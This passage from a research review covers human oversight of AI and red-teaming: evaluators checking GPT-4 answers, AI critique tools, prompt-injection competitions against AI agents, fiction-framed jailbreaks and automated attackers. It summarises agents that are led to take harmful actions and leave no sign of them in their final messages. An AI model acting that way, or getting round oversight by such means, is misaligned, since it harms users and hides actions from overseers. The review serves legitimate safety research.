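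The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. In the first wave of 67 people, the guided group did slightly worse, at 72 per cent against 74, a statistically significant difference. In the second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. This happened in both groups, and the bonus did not prevent it. People still distinguished right from wrong answers to some extent. Over the whole task, they multiplied the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong.

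The evaluators' written explanations suggest why research failed to expose more mistakes. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. One person who struggled to understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Poor guidance was part of the problem. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was only 55 per cent even for the suggestions GPT-4 marked as high priority. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about guidance from a better model or a human expert.

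Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73 per cent of the time. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50 and 58. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random. Because the group had only ten people, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 82 per cent.

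Even so, the result suggests a use for independent research. Suppose someone working alone is right 73 per cent of the time, and just as often on the questions the model gets wrong. The person and the model would disagree on about 39 per cent of all questions, and these would include 73 per cent of the model's mistakes. An expert could then concentrate on the disagreements. The expert would catch fewer mistakes in practice, because the person and the model may both get the same hard questions wrong. Showing the person the model's answer first could also remove many of the disagreements that would have exposed its mistakes.

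### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people alone. Participants answered four-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge, and questions from QuALITY about 5,000-word stories. They had five minutes for each story question, too little to read the story in full.

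| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

These figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each task, who had scored 84 or 89 per cent without the model and so did not need its help. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, but evaluators of a new system would not have those answers.

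Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which requires no skill at judging its arguments.

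A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose people know the answers to 43 per cent of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Alone, they would score 43 + 57 × 0.25 ≈ 57 per cent. If they accepted the model's direct answers instead of guessing, and 57 per cent of those answers were right, they would score 43 + 57 × 0.57 ≈ 75 per cent. Both figures match the table. But knowledge is rarely all or nothing, and a model probably does worse on questions that people find hard.

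People ask the model more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. To measure the effect of questioning, researchers would have to randomly vary how many messages people could send.

On QuALITY, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, and people could hardly have known the answers to questions about a story they had not read. Some asked the model for a quotation from the story and then checked it, which is a much more direct check than reading about surgery for twenty minutes. The gain on QuALITY is better evidence that people can use an unreliable model well, at least when it can direct them to something they can quickly verify.

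### Deference, automation bias and confirmation-seeking

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence in Study 2 to confirmation bias. Another possible contributor is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Alternatively, people may have deferred to a source they had good reason to trust.

Someone who knows only that a model is right three times out of four should give its answer a probability of 75 per cent, even on the questions it gets wrong. In Study 1, the typical probability that people gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent, and deference to the model can explain most of that rise. The final figure is slightly too high, but people had been told only that the model was right most of the time, and they had also heard its arguments.

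An unsuccessful search for contradictions can also be a good reason for more confidence. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. A person who starts at 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, and finds no contradiction should update to

3 × (0.95 / 0.60) = 4.75 to 1, or about 83 per cent

Even without any bias, this person will become more confident in 60 per cent of the wrong answers. In the other 40 per cent, the contradiction should reduce the odds to 3 × (0.05 / 0.40) = 0.375 to 1, a probability of about 27 per cent. The average probability for wrong answers is then 0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 27 ≈ 61 per cent, well below the original 75.

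People who correctly judge how strong each piece of evidence is should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more. In Study 2, participants' confidence in wrong answers rose, so reasonable deference to GPT-4 does not fully explain the result. Participants may have looked mainly for support or given too much weight to an unsuccessful search. They may also have trusted GPT-4 too little when they first read its answer, then corrected this later. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so the online sources for those questions may have been unusually misleading.

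The instructions could also have encouraged a narrow search. In the first wave, people who finished early had to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer, which is a positive test strategy. A person can confirm five true claims about a medical condition and still miss the false step that leads to the wrong treatment.

The data show excessive confidence in a set of wrong answers, but not its cause. To isolate automation bias, researchers could tell some people that the answers came from an AI and others that the same answers came from a human expert with the same track record. To detect confirmation-seeking, they could check how often participants looked for evidence favouring the other answer, and whether they dismissed it when they found it, since participants recorded their screens.

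Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested. They cite earlier studies in which judges did better after a debate between two advocates than after hearing one advocate who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But they knew of no public test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than simply seeing the answer a frontier model preferred.

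### AI-written critiques

An AI can point out possible faults and let the evaluator decide which are real, instead of arguing for both sides. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labellers listed faults in summaries of longer texts, either unaided or with up to eight AI-written criticisms that they could accept, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had deliberately hidden.

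Labellers found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time with AI help and 27 per cent without it. The writers of those summaries judged 71 per cent of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73 per cent when they did not. Although these shares were similar, labellers with help submitted more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labellers edited only 15 per cent of the AI criticisms they used.

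OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe them, so that each program had a known flaw. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

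CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to contain more real bugs and more imaginary ones, so the researchers generated several critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

Reward model's score + length weight × number of passages criticised

Raising the length weight favours critiques that cover more of the code, at the risk of more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they acted mainly as a filter, which helps remove false flaws but does little to catch ones the AI missed.

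Today's critics are far more capable. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. An evaluator could therefore find more flaws by consulting several critics, but would also have to deal with all their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

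All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. But in the 2022 summary experiment, most of the AI criticisms were about something the summary had left out. A critic can find what a summary omits by comparing it with the original text, but a critic of a research paper has to realise what should have been there. Someone evaluating a chatbot's medical advice usually has no original text to compare it with either, and a missing warning can be as serious as a false statement.

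In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human review. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. Several AI critics may therefore add less variety than the same number of people.

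These 2026 results measure what critics find, not how people use the criticisms. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) provides a little evidence about how people use them. Four people who shared one AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four people's ratings, or it may have drawn their attention to the same real faults. A sample of one paper and four people is too small to tell which.

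Making evaluators justify their decisions may not ensure that they check a criticism. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students explained in writing why they accepted or rejected flawed AI suggestions about their work. When students accepted a suggestion, they most often gave only a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding". When they rejected one because of faulty logic, they usually identified the fault. When they rejected one whose flaw depended on context, they often just called the change unnecessary.

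### Preference labels without a correct answer

Most of these experiments used planted flaws or questions with known answers. Their results apply best to preference labelling when one reply contains a checkable mistake, such as a bug or a wrong dose. A critique that identifies the mistake can help a labeller choose the better reply.

The only direct evidence on comparisons is less encouraging. Saunders and colleagues first tried giving critiques to labellers who were choosing between answers, and measured their accuracy against the judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy. Model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance, and the researchers dropped the experiment. It would be worth repeating, because today's models write much better critiques. However, if all five people favoured confident writing, this measure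 would count a labeller as wrong for resisting it.

When two replies differ only in tone, or in how they balance comfort against frankness, there may be no mistake to correct. Suppose 70 per cent of labellers prefer reply A, and this falls to 60 per cent after they read an argument for each reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the replies' scores falls by about half, from 0.85 to 0.41. The labels alone don't show whether the labellers noticed real merits in B or just became less certain.

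A critic model can also introduce bias. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with a reward model based on contractors' ratings of critiques, so any fault that contractors tended to overrate could become more prominent in its critiques. In the 2022 experiment, critiques lowered labellers' average rating of AI-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This would not affect a comparison if both replies lost the same amount, but if the critic produces more criticism of longer replies, labellers may start to prefer short ones.

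Researchers could measure both the benefit and the harm of AI critiques by taking pairs of replies that labellers like about equally and planting a factual error in one reply from each pair, chosen at random. Only some labellers would see the critiques. If critiques help, those labellers should choose the sound reply more often. Researchers could also use unaltered pairs to measure how often critiques change labellers' choices without a planted error.

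## How far the evidence transfers

Most of the experiments so far have studied students or crowdworkers doing short text tasks. A developer who applies the results to professional red-teaming in 2026 assumes that experts search in much the same way, that testing an AI agent that acts over many steps resembles testing a chatbot, and that a wider search leads to a safer system. Some of the evidence, including the experiment with 45 versions of red-teaming instructions, came from AI attackers and may not apply to people at all.

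### From students to experts

Expertise offers some protection. In the 1994 study of software testers, experts still favoured positive tests, but less than novices did. Trained network attackers are closer to red-teamers than software testers are. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 61 of them, all of whom had passed a cybersecurity skills test. They had two days to break into the simulated company network mentioned earlier and steal data. For 41 participants, the researchers planted cues meant to trigger particular biases, such as accounts whose names wrongly suggested administrator rights. The other 20 had no such cues.

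Attackers who faced the cues made less progress and aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the real route to the target. The difference in progress only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495), while the difference in commands was clearer (p = 0.003).

But a decoy can also waste the time of an unbiased attacker, who has good reason to look at an account that seems to belong to an administrator. A third group facing ordinary decoys would have helped separate bias from reasonable curiosity. The groups also took part in different months, and the researchers separately recruited some of the attackers who faced the cues.

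The evidence on confirmation-seeking is even weaker. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* lists false files and altered commands that encouraged attackers to keep pursuing a dead end, but these cues also targeted people's reluctance to abandon work they had already done. One of the strongest effects came from a cue that exploited loss aversion instead. The experiment shows that planted information can misdirect skilled people for hours, which is relevant to the worked example in Dana's instructions, but it can't show which bias was responsible. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes research on attackers' biases as a young field.

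Radiologists also search for faults. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* defines *satisfaction of search* as the tendency to stop looking for further abnormalities after finding a probable diagnosis. Dana would be doing the same if she stopped checking a reply after finding the scam email and missed the false statement about bank refunds beside it.

In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, researchers showed 12 practising radiologists a random number between 0 and 100 and told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram contained cancer. The radiologists' own estimates, given before they saw the image, followed the number closely (a correlation of 0.68), which was sensible because they had no other information. Their behaviour after seeing the image matters more, and the researchers report that radiologists with prior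 diagnostic information can overlook breast cancer.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a real case in which a radiologist in 2015 judged calcium deposits in a 43-year-old woman's breast to be benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and further tests found an early form of cancer. One case chosen with hindsight can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the value of a second reader.

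Knowing about these biases may not be enough to prevent them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that attempts to reduce diagnostic errors with debiasing methods have failed in other medical specialties. An early idea can also do more harm in red-teaming than in radiology, because Dana creates everything she looks at, whereas a radiologist looks at an image that already exists.

### What people without AI expertise find

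Specialists can also miss failures outside their expertise. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues analysed a 2023 competition at a US university in which 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts that had produced biased output. The researchers reran 66 of the prompts on nine models and counted 53 as reproducible.

Their standard was generous. A prompt that asked for a story or other text passed if any of the nine models gave even one biased answer. A prompt that offered two options passed if any model chose the same option in more than 70 per cent of 20 runs. A model that chose by coin toss would do that about 4 per cent of the time, so with nine such models, a prompt would have a 32 per cent chance of passing:

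1 − (1 − 0.041)⁹ ≈ 0.32

Guo and colleagues identified seven strategies from interviews with nine participants. Four of them, such as asking the AI to play a role, also appear in the expert literature. The other three relied more on knowledge of society than on knowledge of AI. For example, one participant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about subjects on which they could recognise a one-sided answer. Experts also used technical methods that none of the participants mentioned.

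Guo and colleagues compared kinds of strategy but did not measure the success rates of expert prompts. Their study therefore does not establish the claim in Penn State's press release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, that the participants' strategies were "just as effective" as technical ones. "Lay" is also a loose description, since six of the nine interviewees came from computing or related fields.

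The study therefore supports adding people with different knowledge to a red team more than replacing the experts. Penn State reports that the winning entry showed a bias toward conventional beauty, in which models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne. A specialist working through a list of protected groups might never have tested for this.

### From chatbots to agents

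An AI agent can read messages, run programs and operate websites. If it chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, it can follow almost ten million different sequences. A harm category such as "fraud" therefore includes a much wider range of behaviour for an agent than for a chatbot that writes one reply, and a single test in that category reveals less.

The best records come from two public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one in which almost 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Most of the successful attacks were specific to one scenario and model, but a substantial minority worked much more widely after small changes.

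*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a successor competition with 464 participants, 272,000 attempts and 41 scenarios. It divides the agents into those that call software tools, those that write code and those that operate a computer through its screen. The most successful strategies were quite different for each type, and only one ranked in the top three for more than one type. A red-teamer who has learned to attack a coding agent may therefore need to learn new strategies to attack one that books hotels.

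Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and four of the five groups each came from a single person. Reusing a successful attack makes sense in a competition with prizes, so the repetition need not indicate fixation. The reuse also showed how widespread the weakness was.

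Yield and coverage again differed. Only 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds had at least one success. A developer who saw only the success rate might not expect failures in about a third of the scenarios.

The organisers of both competitions supplied the scenarios, so the results can't show whether people would have thought of them themselves. In the 2026 competition, attackers controlled text at just one point and the agent had one turn to respond, though it could take several actions in that turn, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a long task. The models are also older than today's.

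Agents also require labellers to look at actions as well as final messages. In most of the 2026 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the final message. A labeller who compared only the final messages of two agents could easily prefer the one that had done the harm.

### Whether finding more failures makes a system safer

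In 2021, two research groups tested whether training on examples that people wrote to fool a model improves the model in general. The models are now very old, but the comparisons are cleaner than most.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either with no model present or while trying to fool one. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay.

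Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of 12 other datasets. On biomedical questions, for example, the model BERT gave the exact answer this often:

| Training questions | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Written without a model | 35.1% |
| Written to fool a model, successful or not | 30.3% |
| Written to fool a model, successful only | 23.5% |

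There were exceptions, including a dataset that requires arithmetic. The disadvantage also often shrank when the researchers added the new questions to the original training data. But a random selection of the adversarial questions was typically more useful than the successful ones alone. If Dana submits only her best transcripts, her employer may lose useful training data as well as a record of the attempts that failed.

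The questions also show that trying to fool a model changes what people ask about. In samples of equal size, 148 questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 written to fool BERT. Among the questions that did fool it, the number was 50. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that people noticed BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. Because people were randomly assigned, this is unusually good evidence that the task shifted their attention, although it can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of seeing the model's answers.

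Those workers faced a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write statements about ten passages over 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model. Another tried to fool a fixed model that judged whether each statement followed from its passage. A third faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round, so old tricks gradually stopped working.

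After four rounds, training on the statements written without a model gave the best results. After 20 rounds, training on those written against the changing model did best, with 84.4 per cent accuracy on a test written by experts. It led to 26 per cent fewer errors than training on the statements written without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79 per cent for the latter. The statements written against the changing model also used a wider vocabulary and were less alike.

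If Dana's employer fixed the fiction trick overnight, she would likewise have to think of something else in the morning, which could widen her search without new instructions. However, all three methods led to similar accuracy on datasets beyond the ten passages. The repeated rounds improved the model on passages that people had covered with hundreds of examples each, but there was no sign of a benefit elsewhere.

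Collecting more failures does not guarantee a safer system. In a more recent experiment, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one model to attack another while training the second to refuse. The defender learned from up to 64 successful attacks in each of 12 rounds, yet the median success rate of the training attacks rose from about 4 to 40 per cent. The defender may still have become safer against other attacks, because the attacker was also improving and Tava did not score the tests set aside for the end.

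### The case for depth

A broad search with a few tests in each area is likely to find common failures but miss rare ones. Five tests have a 67 per cent chance of finding a failure that affects one prompt in five, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding one that affects one prompt in a hundred. Dana would need about 300 tests in the same area to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the rarer failure. If that failure could help someone build a weapon, those 300 tests may be a better use of time than running five tests on each of 60 minor harms.

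Repeated tests also show how serious a known failure is. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many no longer worked. A single success could be a fluke or a dependable way to control the agent, and each would call for a different response. If Dana reruns an attack 20 times and it works ten times, the true success rate is plausibly between about 30 and 70 per cent, which is imprecise but much more informative than a single success.

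Even a low failure rate matters when many people use a system. If each hostile message has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over an agent, and the chances are independent, an agent that reads 1,000 such messages has a 99 per cent chance of being taken over at least once.

Persisting with a difficult target can also be worthwhile. The 44 attacks in the final collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attack that takes a long time to find may therefore reveal a more general weakness than dozens of easy ones.

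These arguments support varied tests close to a known failure rather than thirty more scenes about a con man. To find the limits of the fiction trick, Dana could keep the scam and change the setting to a translation exercise, then keep the novel and change the crime. She could also remove the fiction to check whether it makes any difference. A team could run a few tests in every area, then divide the rest according to how severe the failures are, while reserving some for severe harms that have not yet appeared.

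### From people to machines and back

Machines can narrow their search too. In Tava's experiment, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each harmful request and learned from those that succeeded. Its training signal for each prompt was

Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four of the 16 prompts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes prompts like the four successful ones more likely, and the formula gives no extra reward to a prompt that differs from the others.

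Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of eight prompts for the same request. In each of three runs, the attacker kept only 61 to 63 per cent of its original variety after 12 rounds. Its success rate against the original defender rose from 0–4 per cent to 58–85 per cent, counting only its first prompt for each request.

Dana would recognise the change in the attacker's strategy. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical situation, but 63 per cent of the successes near the end of training did. The share varied widely between runs. At the final update, it was 79 per cent in one run and 32 per cent in another.

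Part of the loss of variety may come from the measure, because the trained attacker wrote longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length raised the retained variety to between 68 and 72 per cent. Nobody checked by hand whether the attacks had become less varied in substance. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some results, which makes the statistics look more certain than they are. In two of the three runs, variety rose at first, so a shorter experiment could have shown the opposite.

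An attacker like this has no belief to confirm and no instruction sheet to anchor it. It is much more like a person paid per success than a person attached to a theory, so the result strengthens the case for considering incentives before psychological explanations.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for confirmation bias using a version of Wason's number task. It measured the ratio of tests that conflicted with a model's current guess to tests that fit it. Among Wason's students, this ratio averaged 1.79 for those who got the rule right first time and 0.24 for those who didn't. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly tested numbers that fit their guess.

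Advice designed for people often helped models. One instruction told them to try an example opposite to the last one in some respect, and another used the DAX and MED version of the task. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent, but their detailed results show that these averages cover only the six models that reasoned at length before answering. For the five that didn't, the instruction to try opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 per cent, while the DAX version, which had helped people a lot, lowered it to 13 per cent.

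Longer reasoning didn't remove the bias either. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent, but its ratio of conflicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. As in Wason's task, the preference for expected cases hurt mainly because the rules were broad.

Training on better searches also helped with some other tasks. A small model trained on its own tests under the opposites instruction got better at working out which objects activate a machine. The share of a set of competition maths problems that it solved at least once over repeated attempts rose from 33 to 60 per cent. A larger model showed no clear gain in maths.

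These experiments make it reasonable to try human debiasing methods on models, but an instruction's success with a model is weak evidence that it will help people. A model doesn't get bored, worry about its pay or remember last week's session. Small differences between models were also enough to reverse the effect of the DAX instruction.

### Whether mixed teams share blind spots

When people miss 40 per cent of failures and machines miss 30 per cent, the two together will miss 12 per cent if their misses are independent. If people also miss every failure the machines miss, the two together will miss 30 per cent, the same as the machines alone.

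Human and automated attacks are likely to differ somewhat. The people in the bias competition used their knowledge of religion, culture and everyday prejudice, while some automated methods search for strings of characters that no person would type. A machine can also work through a list in which a person might lose interest. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated attacker covered all nine risk categories and all 12 attack strategies within its first 500 successes. It also covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations of category and strategy for one type of attack and more than 65 for the other, though a single example was enough for a combination to count as covered.

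Human and automated attackers may also share blind spots, because language models learn from human writing and people still write the automated attackers' instructions. Dana, for example, ended up using fiction, and so did Tava's attacker. A person who only passes the task on to an AI may add very little. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), one team gave its AI only the original challenge text and did no better on that challenge than fully automated teams.

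A developer could measure the overlap by having people and machines test the same system separately. Suppose people find 40 kinds of failure and machines find 50, including 20 that people also found. Machines have then found half of the people's failures. If the two searches are independent, machines have probably found half of all failures, so the total is about 100:

Estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

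Together, the people and the machine have found 70 failures, which leaves about 30 still to find. The true number would be higher if both tend to miss the same failures, because the calculation doesn't count those. The estimate is therefore more useful as a minimum. It also requires people to finish searching before they see the machine's results.

### The main findings and their nearest uses

| Finding | People or models | Task | Outcome measured | Nearest real use |
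|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first answers were wrong (Wason) | 29 students | Finding a number rule | First rule announced | Explaining why an attack works |
| Designs copied an example's flaws (Jansson and Smith) | Engineering students and professionals | Designing products | Features shared with the example | Choosing worked examples for instructions |
| Red-teamers rarely tested advice, which users often flagged (Weidinger and colleagues) | Red-teamers and ordinary users | Talking to chatbots | Share of conversations per cluster | Choosing areas to test |
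| More specific instructions often lowered success (Feffer and colleagues) | AI attackers | Writing attacks | Attack success rate | Instructing automated attackers |
| A map widened the search but didn't increase failures found (Yang and colleagues) | 20 graduate students | Testing a text classifier | Clusters reached and failures found | Testing a narrow product |
| Seeing AI labels first greatly increased agreement with them (Schroeder and colleagues) | 410 crowdworkers | Labelling quotes | Agreement with the AI | AI-assisted labelling |
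| Reversing labels on close pairs did the most damage (Wu) | Two reward models | Scoring replies | Quality of the replies selected | Checking preference labels |
| Research raised confidence in wrong AI answers (Recchia and colleagues) | 106 freelancers | Checking difficult answers | Accuracy and confidence | Evaluating expert-level output |
| Planted cues diverted skilled attackers (Beltz and colleagues) | 61 trained attackers | Attacking a simulated network | Progress and commands on the real route | Briefing security testers |
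| People used social knowledge to expose bias (Guo and colleagues) | 52 students and staff | Eliciting biased output | Reproducible prompts and strategies | Recruiting a varied red team |
| Similar attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 competitors | Attacking AI agents | Successful attacks | Testing how far a known failure extends |
| Adversarial data helped on similar tests but usually hurt on others (Kaushik and colleagues) | 741 question writers and three types of model | Answering questions | Accuracy on other datasets | Training on red-team findings |
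| Twenty rounds against a changing model cut errors by 26 per cent, with no clear gain elsewhere (Wallace and colleagues) | About 100 crowdworkers per method | Judging statements about passages | Accuracy on an expert test and on other datasets | Repeated cycles of testing and repair |
| A trained attacker lost over a third of its variety (Tava) | One attacking model, three runs | Attacking a chatbot | Distance between prompts and success rate | Training automated attackers |
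| Models mostly tested cases they expected to fit (Jhaveri and colleagues) | 11 language model set-ups | Finding number rules | Kinds of test and rules found | Using AI to explain failures |
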